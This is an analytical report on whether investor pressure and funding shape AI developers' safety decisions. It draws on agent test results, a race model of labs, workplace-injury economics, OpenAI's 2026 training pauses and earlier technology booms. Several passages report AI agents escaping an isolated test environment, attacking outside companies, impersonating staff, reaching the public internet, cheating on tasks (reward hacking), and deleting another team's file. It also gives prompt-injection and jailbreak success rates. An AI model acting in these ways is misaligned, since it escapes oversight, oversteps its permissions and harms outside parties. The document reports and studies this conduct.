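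Some dangerous incidents happen during testing, so a forecast based only on public use would leave them out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. In October, agents in another company's safety test probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data, Epoch AI reported.

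### Whether richer developers' agents misbehave less

Well-funded firms can afford more safety research and testing, so their agents might misbehave less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough check. One of its tests measures "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each agent cheated. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

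| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025 and has the model that cheated least. SpaceXAI had the least capacity of these four developers, and its model did much worse. But Google had more capacity than Anthropic, and even its best model cheated about twice as often as Anthropic's best.

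When each firm is represented by its best model, the rank correlation between more capacity and less cheating is 0.8. With only four firms, chance would produce a correlation at least that high 17% of the time. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead, the correlation falls to 0.4. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a difference that the company's wealth can't explain. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Training choices, model size and model age probably matter more than the developer's budget, and competition and investor pressure may too.

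Funding alone doesn't explain the results for open-weight models either. According to Faisal, the four in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. They include models from Z.ai and Moonshot, which have relatively small budgets, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also places one from Nvidia among the worst performers. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any of the four.

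The order changes in a test of prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers allowed 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rates. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia is far richer than most AI developers, but its model was the easiest to manipulate.

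Gray Swan's results also have wide margins of error. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to say with confidence that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. A model that rarely cheats in these 25 scenarios may cheat more often in other work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, all five tried to break the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

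An attack that rarely works can still succeed if people keep trying. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse has a 2.9% chance of success. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.971⁵⁰), though the provider may ban them long before the 50th attempt.

A widely used model can likewise cause more incidents than a worse-behaved model that is used less. If agents running GPT-6.2 Astra did 100 times as many tasks as agents running Grok 4.7, and both cheated at the rates measured in the test, the GPT-6.2 Astra agents would produce about 1.6 times as many cases of cheating. A richer developer can therefore have better-behaved agents and still be responsible for more harm, because its funding also pays for the capacity to serve many more users.

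## Judging how financial pressure changes safety decisions

A developer that finds a problem in a nearly finished model can release it anyway or spend more time and money on a fix. Investors who want revenue or a lead over rivals may push the firm to release early. But their money may also pay for testing that a poorer firm would skip, and let the firm survive a delay. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of harm and on who pays for it.

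### The race argument

Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how a large reward for arriving first can weaken AI developers' incentive to be careful. Gan (2026) quantifies a similar argument in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan models a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of them all. Each lab tries to maximise

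payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving later × (prize × chance of winning it + what the lab is worth anyway)

Labs compete for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

With three equal labs, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a lab's payoff, of which 0.25% comes from getting the money sooner and 2.5% from the better chance of winning. Arriving earlier also adds danger, but a lab that waits a month alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. At the racing pace, a cut of that size would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

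If the same rule bound all three labs, none could overtake the others by speeding up. The labs would then gain from delaying another month whenever that cut the hazard by more than 0.25%. This difference produces the large gap between racing and coordination in Gan's results.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
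| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the value of a head start so that three racing labs would choose to spend half their computing on capability research, which reproduces the 18 months. The model estimates how much labs would slow down under a common rule if the other assumptions held. Because the 18 months was built in, the model isn't evidence that labs race this fast.

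The 69-month figure depends mainly on how quickly safety research pays off. Gan assumes that each year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, even a common rule would not slow them, because delay would only prolong their exposure to danger. Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to about 4%, so the direction of the result is the same, but the prize's share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes of racing.

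The model does not include investors, but investment would change two of its inputs. Funding another serious competitor adds a lab, and in Gan's main case going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Investors can also make the prize more important by valuing a firm mainly for its chance of dominating the market. When Gan halves the prize's share of the industry's value and leaves the value of a head start unchanged, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

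One cautious lab reduces risk much less than a rule for every lab would. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. So a long delay by one firm might not make the industry much safer, even if the firm's investors would accept it.

Voluntary safety controls have a similar weakness in Gan's model, because labs would use some of the extra safety to develop AI faster. Gan finds that if every lab voluntarily raised safety's share of computing from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety effort under a common rule. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It has no penalties and does not limit how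 fast they develop AI.

### Why a developer might invest in safety anyway

Gan's model leaves out one reason for developers to be careful, which comes from their business customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the customers are travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose reputation or face fines when it makes such mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer model. The developer therefore gains from safety even if nobody blames it for the mistakes.

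The developer may still invest too little in safety. Suppose a $60 million safety programme would save 100 client agencies $1 million each, or $100 million in total. If the developer can recover only 40% of that through higher fees, it gets $40 million and won't run the programme. The agencies would be better off if they all contributed, but each negotiates its own fee and has little reason to pay for the others' benefit.

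Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers total investment in safety, though a strict one could make AI unprofitable to sell or use.

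Tsoy's developer chooses how much to spend on safety and has no rivals, while Gan's labs choose how fast to develop AI and gain nothing from serving customers. Tsoy's analysis covers frequent, fairly small errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophes, which are the only harm in Gan's. Both analyses could be right about the same firm, which might work hard to stop its chatbot giving bad refund advice while rushing to train a model that endangers everyone.

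The source of a firm's money therefore matters to a forecaster. A developer that depends on sales to businesses loses income when its models misbehave, while one that depends on funding rounds may see no financial effect until the next round. Investors in a firm with many business customers may also want safety for financial reasons. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who considers AI agent failures a risk to the investment because they could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust.

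### Finance and injuries at work

Neither model uses data on how firms have behaved under financial pressure. Researchers have studied this in other industries using the workplace injury records that US employers must keep.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, it had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing.

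To better test whether cash flow affects injuries, "Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety" used three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Its estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduces injuries by 8% to 12%. Safety is easy to cut when money is short because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. US investigators partly blamed cost-cutting for the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, because the company had decided not to replace a worn valve.

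Rich firms can be under pressure too. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that listed companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts had about 12% more injuries than others. OHS Insider gives the yearly rates as one worker in 24, against one in 27 elsewhere. Injuries rose most where these companies had cut discretionary spending or got more output from each worker, which is consistent with managers skimping on training or hurrying people to reach the target.

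The effect was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised workers' compensation costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Outside pressure can therefore partly offset pressure from investors.

Private equity buyouts are a way to test how leaving the stock market affects a company's safety. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell by 11% to 15% after buyouts of listed companies, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere, although many people would expect such owners to cut safety to save money. Inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

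Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which should have made safety worse. Injuries did fall less in the more indebted buyouts, though the data on debt were incomplete. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely. Injuries also fell more at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure before the buyout, such as shareholders who traded often. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found the reverse change in US coal mines, where safety got worse under listed companies, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most.

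### Why the findings differ

These studies measure different kinds of financial pressure. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates two of them using US metal mines. When metal prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased, because each hour spent on safety cost the mine more in lost production. When a mine received more cash but its output was no more valuable, injuries fell, because the mine could more easily afford safety. Higher metal prices also brought in more cash, but the incentive to produce quickly generally had the larger effect in these mines.

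Safety also depends on who controls the firm. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain influence over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety then deteriorates because lenders press for lower costs. However, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* links coverage by more analysts to fewer injuries and more discussion of safety on calls with investors. This is hard to reconcile with the buyout study, in which injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed. Whether analysts improve or harm safety may depend on whether they ask about it or only about profit, but neither study can confirm that.

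Leading AI developers look most like mines in a price boom. They have plenty of cash and more demand than they can meet, so every week of delay is expensive. If the mining result also applied to AI developers, their wealth would not be enough to make them careful.

There are good reasons to doubt that evidence about workplace injuries carries over exactly to AI catastrophes. A firm pays for many of its workers' injuries through compensation, higher wages and lost production. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in injuries was associated with a 6.1% fall in a firm's value. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be outsiders, so a developer would have less financial reason to prevent it. Injuries are also common enough for managers to notice when safety slips, while a developer could take a growing risk of catastrophe for years without anything going wrong.

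### OpenAI's restructuring

The clearest case of investors influencing an AI firm is OpenAI's change of legal structure. Before the change, a non-profit controlled the company and capped its investors' profits. In October 2025, after an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, still under the non-profit's control. Such a corporation has to consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns.

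SoftBank, the Japanese company leading OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, had said that the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Pressure from investors was therefore very likely one cause of the restructuring. It is much harder to show that the new structure has made any particular model less safe.

Stock market listings could prompt the next change. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to list at a good price. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A trust with a mission to benefit humanity has power over its board, but a large enough majority of investors can end that arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public duties could lead some investors to pay less for its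 shares. If so, shareholders would have a financial reason to weaken those duties.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the main safety decision with the company's executives. An internal group recommends safeguards, the executives can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the executives. Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision is close to the behaviour in Gan's model, but it responds to competitors, and there is no public evidence that investors asked for it.

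### The two training pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence that a developer under heavy commercial pressure can still pause. In August the company announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the halt to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The company wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

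Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing at the time, and that Anthropic had said four days earlier that it did not need to pause. Both facts should have made it harder for OpenAI to stop. But investors may have welcomed a short pause, since a second attack just before the listing could have cost them far more. OpenAI also faced pressure from staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause.

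The pause also sacrificed fairly little progress. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress is about half a point, much less than the error in a single score. OpenAI potentially gave up more by keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no announced end date.

The September pause had an even clearer trigger. On 20 September a model in training reached the public internet, which OpenAI had assumed could not happen when it argued that the training was safe. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped that run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had checked the fix. It also decided not to resume training that model. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the other work resumed on 1 October.

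The incident is enough to explain this pause, and there is no sign that investors caused it. Investors could have influenced when it ended, but there is no public record of what they and OpenAI's executives said to each other. The pause lasted eleven days, which is too short to show what the company would do if safety required a year's delay. Freedman expects the length of such safety efforts to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

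### How much developers spend on safety

No leading developer publishes a safety budget that outsiders could compare with its rivals'. The best recent figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses computing equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. That is a share of the monitored inference, not of OpenAI's whole budget. If the monitored inference made up a quarter of a $10 billion computing bill, monitoring would cost about $500 million, or 5% of the bill. This would not include safety research or staff.

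OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Unless it saves money elsewhere, the cost reduces its profits, so investors bear it. They may tolerate this only while revenue is growing quickly.

Published research gives a rough idea of what developers used to prioritise. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None were on controlling a model that might be working against its developer. Firms did the most work where safety helped sales, as Tsoy's model would predict.

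However, paper counts are a poor substitute for budgets. A firm may keep its most useful safety work secret, and one paper can cost a hundred times as much as another. The survey also ends before the incidents that led to OpenAI's pauses, so it is an outdated guide to current priorities. Published safety policies are no better as an indicator of spending. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, but most of the measures in them were voluntary.

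### What an assessor should look for

Five kinds of information help to judge whether financial pressure is likely to affect a firm's safety decisions.

| What to check | Sign of greater pressure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cash runway | The firm needs new money within about a year | Spending commitments can grow quickly |
| Release deadlines | Launch dates depend on a funding payment, an earnings target or a rival's launch | Internal deadlines are usually secret |
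| Investors' control rights | Investors or lenders can replace directors or end safety arrangements | The terms may be in private contracts |
| Safety spending | Its share of computing and staff falls as models become more capable | Firms define safety differently |
| Liability cover | Possible damages far exceed the firm's assets and insurance | Policies are private and may exclude catastrophes |

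Cash runway is how long a firm can keep paying its bills without raising money. Estimates of it should include a bad case. If Anthropic's revenue fell to half of October's rate and stayed there, it would take in about $40 billion a year. In the first year it would owe about $70 billion for computing and $30 billion for other costs, leaving a shortfall of $60 billion. Its computing commitments then rise to roughly $120 billion a year, if they fall due evenly until the end of 2030, which would increase the yearly shortfall to about $110 billion. The nearly $240 billion it should have after its IPO would last about two and a half years.

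Anthropic is therefore unlikely to skip a month of testing because it can't afford the month. Now that its shares trade publicly, quarterly profit forecasts are more likely to put pressure on it. An assessor could check whether its releases start to cluster just before quarters end, and whether it tests those releases for less time. Commercial targets can have the same effect at a private firm, as they did at the driverless-car company Cruise.

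An assessor should check control rights again whenever a firm gets into financial trouble, because its lenders may then gain influence. To judge safety spending, the assessor should ask for separate figures on computing, staff and days of testing. A firm that doubles its safety staff but halves the time they have before each release may not be any safer. Cohn and Wardlaw note that even industrial companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, so an honest firm may not have these figures ready.

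Liability affects a firm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the firm can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. If investors add $40 billion and the firm keeps the money, its expected loss rises to $500 million, so more funding can make a firm more careful.

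Insurance might close some of the remaining gap. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that an insurer can make a firm safer by inspecting it, charging more for greater risks and refusing to cover the worst. But insurance also weakens the firm's reason to be careful, since someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks this is possible for catastrophes at leading AI developers but unlikely unless governments intervene. One option is to require developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, perhaps one they own jointly. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owns by itself.

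An assessor should find out what an AI developer's insurance policy covers, up to what amount, and whether the insurer has inspected the developer's training and testing. A large policy against copyright claims or faulty advice gives the developer no added reason to prevent a catastrophe.

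## Using earlier booms: railways, telecoms and 1980s AI

The AI boom is still under way, so nobody can yet compare what investors paid with what they finally got. Earlier technology booms have ended, and their records show how much money went in, what it built and how long people took to use it. The railway records also cover accidents.

### How often a major innovation brings a bubble

A stock market bubble is a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) covers 51 major innovations that companies introduced between 1825 and 2000. Statistical tests on the share prices of the firms behind each innovation found a bubble in 73% of cases. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points because the sample is small.

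INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) reports that bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when it was more visible to the public at launch, and when it could produce indirect network effects. These effects occur when an innovation helps other industries grow around it, as the smartphone did for apps, to use the study's example. AI fits all three descriptions, so a bubble in AI shares would be normal for such a technology, whether or not it lives up to investors' hopes.

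The 73% is the share of major innovations that had bubbles. Forecasters usually want the reverse, the share of technologies with bubbles that turn out to be major. Suppose 100 new technologies excite investors and 40 prove major. At the study's rate, 29 of those 40 have bubbles. If half of the other 60 do too, there are 59 bubbles, and seeing one raises the chance that a technology is major only from 40% to 49%. A real estimate would need data on failed technologies, which the sample leaves out.

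The fall in prices doesn't show that the technology failed, either. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $300 and then drops to $150, while the whole market gains 20%. Investors who bought at the peak have lost half their money, but those who held the share throughout have gained 50% and beaten the market. Sorescu and colleagues found that, on average, the innovating firms' shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end. These firms also typically sold new shares during the bubble, and raised more when it was larger, so inflated prices gave them money to spend.

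### British railways in the 1840s

British investors put £43.9 million into railways in 1847, or 7.3% of the country's economic output, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). For comparison, the $770 billion that Epoch AI projected for hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 is about 2.5% of US output.

The 1840s boom followed a smaller one that had turned out well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes how railway shares rose sharply in 1835 and 1836 and then slumped. In January 1840 the market valued £18.0 million of investment in the newer lines at only £14.9 million. Investors kept paying for construction, partly because they had already spent so much, and by early 1843 the established railways were paying dividends of 4.3%, compared with about 3% on government bonds. Share prices in 1840 were therefore a poor guide to the railways'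 future. The success of the first boom was also a poor guide, and it encouraged investors to finance a much larger one.

In the second boom, share prices peaked in 1845, Parliament's approvals of new lines in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings of new track in 1848. Douglas Galton, an army engineer at the government's Board of Trade, which oversaw railways, later counted how much of the approved track had opened. The table uses figures from his *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*.

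| Year of approval | Miles approved | Miles open by the end of 1858 | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 792 | 98% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,389 | 88% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 2,214 | 49% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 317 | 23% |

Getting a railway approved by Parliament took much more commitment than issuing a press release, because the company first had to survey the route and defend it at hearings. Even so, companies built less than half of what Parliament approved at the peak of the boom. They formally abandoned most of the rest or let their legal powers to build it expire.

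The lines that did open earned much less than investors expected. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that promoters promised construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile, or 10% of the cost. Actual costs were usually 50% to 100% higher, and the new lines seem to have brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, or 2.5% to 5% of the cost. Running the trains took about half of that revenue, which left investors a yearly return of only 1.3% to 2.5% of the construction cost. This fits Galton's figure of 1.88% for the average dividend on ordinary shares in 1849.

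Ordinary railway shareholders lost the most. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, and the novelist Charlotte Brontë was one of many people who lost much of their savings. Lenders to the railways still received average interest of 4.67% in 1849.

Historians disagree about how foolish the railway investors were. Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available at the time showed demand would be too low. Gareth Campbell replies that share prices followed the railways' real prospects. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found very few naive investors in the companies' records. They also found that railway insiders had invested substantial sums and did no better than other experienced investors. Even if the prices were reasonable, the insiders' results are a reason not to treat insiders'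 own investments as evidence that a forecast is right.

Some railway companies may have had good reason to build lines that earned little. Campbell and Turner argue in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* that established railways promoted new routes and bought other companies to protect their positions from rivals. A hyperscaler could also be spending on AI to protect its position, so its capital expenditure doesn't prove that it expects high returns.

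Railway use grew more slowly than the track. Revenue per mile fell by about a quarter between 1845 and 1849, as the network more than doubled, and did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. By 1858 the railways were carrying 139 million passengers a year, about three times the rate of early 1847. Fares hardly changed in the 1850s. In England, third-class passengers paid an average of 0.87 old pence a mile in 1852 and 0.88 in 1858. The public gained mainly because trains reached many more places.

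### Railway accidents and safety rules

The table shows the number of railway passengers killed or injured through no fault of their own. The 1847 figures come from an official return reprinted in The Annual Register's *Railway accidents* (2019). A minister gave the later figures to Parliament, and Hansard's *Railway accidents question* records them.

| Period | Passengers | Killed | Killed per million | Injured | Injured per million |
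|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 1847 | 23 million | 14 | 0.61 | 48 | 2.1 |
| 1852 | 89 million | 10 | 0.11 | 372 | 4.2 |
| 1853 | 102 million | 16 | 0.16 | 280 | 2.7 |
| 1854 | 114 million | 12 | 0.11 | 331 | 2.9 |
| 1855 | 118 million | 10 | 0.08 | 311 | 2.6 |
| 1856 | 125 million | 8 | 0.06 | 282 | 2.3 |

Injuries rose as the railway network grew, but deaths fell, both in total and per journey. The death rates are uncertain because one bad collision could change a year's figure. Injuries per journey doubled between 1847 and 1852 and then fell back, although some of the rise may reflect fuller reporting.

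Passengers killed through no fault of their own were a small share of railway deaths. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* lists 281 people killed in 1856. Of these, 142 were workers, 112 were neither workers nor passengers, and 27 were passengers, including the eight in the table who were not at fault. A forecaster who used only the table would have missed 97% of the deaths. The official total was probably too low as well, because the railway companies supplied the figures. In 1868 they reported about 150 deaths, while death certificates recorded 797.

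Some safety rules came before the railway boom. According to ORR's *175 years making Britain's railways safer*, the Board of Trade appointed its first railway inspector in 1840 and gained the power to delay the opening of unsafe lines in 1842. Serious accidents became less frequent at first. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reproduces a report of 28 serious accidents in the last five months of 1840 and 29 in the whole of 1841. Officials credited much of the improvement to better signals, lamps and timetables, which the inspector had recommended.

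Once a line had opened, however, its owners could run it as they liked. The Board of Trade investigated 71 accidents in 1856 and blamed only three entirely on circumstances nobody could have guarded against. In one case, a company with too few competent drivers let a man who could not read its rulebook drive an express train, which came off the rails. Galton, who wrote the Board's report, still opposed detailed safety laws because they might hold back improvements. He wanted public investigations of serious accidents instead.

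Ministers were slow to regulate railway safety. They declined to legislate in 1857 because deaths and injuries were falling relative to travel, and they refused again in 1863, according to Hansard. Inspectors gained a formal power to investigate accidents only in 1871, 24 years after railway spending peaked. Parliament made safer signalling and continuous brakes compulsory on passenger lines in 1889, after a collision near Armagh killed about 80 people. A government could make the 1857 argument about AI today, since recorded incidents per use have fallen while the total has grown.

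### Telecoms from 1996 to 2001

The United States opened its telecoms markets to more competition in 1996. Over the next five years, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in cables, switches and mobile networks. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre in the US cost about $100 billion, and that European mobile companies paid a similar amount for 3G radio licences. The licence fees went to governments and did not pay for any networks, so a forecaster who counted them as investment would have overestimated new capacity.

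Fibre companies badly overestimated demand. Executives often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean a 2,000-fold increase in three years. It was doubling about once a year, which meant an eightfold increase over three years. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, so cables already in the ground could carry far more data. By widely quoted estimates, less than 5% of the fibre was in use around 2001.

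The network operator Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers lost heavily. One supplier, the network equipment maker Lucent, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing to buy its products, an earlier form of circular financing.

New owners then bought the networks cheaply. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, whose network had cost more than $10 billion. Prices on some long-distance routes fell by around 90%. Use caught up with capacity within the decade. About 3% of US adults had broadband at home in 2000, and about half did in 2007. YouTube, which started in 2005, benefited from capacity that earlier investors had lost money on.

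### AI in the 1980s

Railway and fibre investors paid too much but mostly got working technology, whereas investors in 1980s AI often did not get it.

Much of the money went into expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders, and it saved the company tens of millions of dollars. Other companies set up their own AI departments, and by 1985 they were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Start-ups sold them expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language.

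Governments had larger ambitions. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion over about a decade. Its planners wanted computers that could reason, translate and converse in ordinary language. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. The agency hoped to produce a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

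The Japanese project built working parallel computers, but they could not converse or reason as its planners had hoped. DARPA's vehicle reached about 20 kilometres an hour on a test road, and shadows could confuse it. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become as fast and cost much less. DARPA sharply cut its AI funding at about the same time.

The main technical limit was that people had to write down all the knowledge an expert system used. Rules worked well for a narrow job such as choosing computer parts, but the system failed when it met a case its developers had not foreseen. Adding rules could also create conflicts. A system with 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs that might interact, and one with 10,000 rules has about 50 million. XCON eventually had thousands of rules, and its engineers had to change about half of them every year. More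 money could pay for more rules, but the system would still lack common sense and be unable to learn from experience.

In the 1980s, researchers already had early methods for learning from examples, but they lacked the computing power and data to use them on hard problems. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could perform at most 1.9 billion operations a second and cost roughly $15 million. If DARPA had spent its whole $1 billion on Cray-2s, the machines would have needed about ten years to repeat the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. One H100 could do it in 32 hours. There was also no web to collect training text from.

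A forecaster in 1985 could have measured the funding and the computing power correctly and still expected far too much, because turning computing power into capability required methods that did not exist yet. The spending did have some useful results. In 1991 the US military used an AI planning program to move troops and supplies for the Gulf War, and DARPA later said this program alone had repaid its decades of AI funding.

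### Whether bubbles help innovation

Morck argues that bubbles can make a country richer even when they ruin investors. In the studies Morck cites, corporate research typically returns 10% to 15% a year to the firm but 40% to 85% to society, because other firms build on the results. Careful investors who require a 12% return would reject a project that returns 8% to the firm and 50% to society, but investors in a bubble might fund it. If the project were a canal, railway or power grid, the public would still have it after the crash.

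The railways offer some support for this view. Odlyzko quotes an 1841 reviewer who accepted that Britain would have built less than a tenth of its railways if promoters had given honest estimates. Odlyzko's figures also imply that investment outside the railways rose from about £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, although critics of the boom worried that it would take money from the rest of the economy. Estimates of total investment in this period are rough.

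Bubbles also waste money. Odlyzko (2016) cites research by Mark Casson suggesting that a better-designed rail network could have served Britain before the First World War with 25% to 35% less track and cost. Some of that waste came from inexperience, so a slower build-out might have avoided part of it. When investors borrow heavily, a crash can also damage banks and the wider economy. Studies that Morck cites find that output falls 2% to 10% below trend after financial crises.

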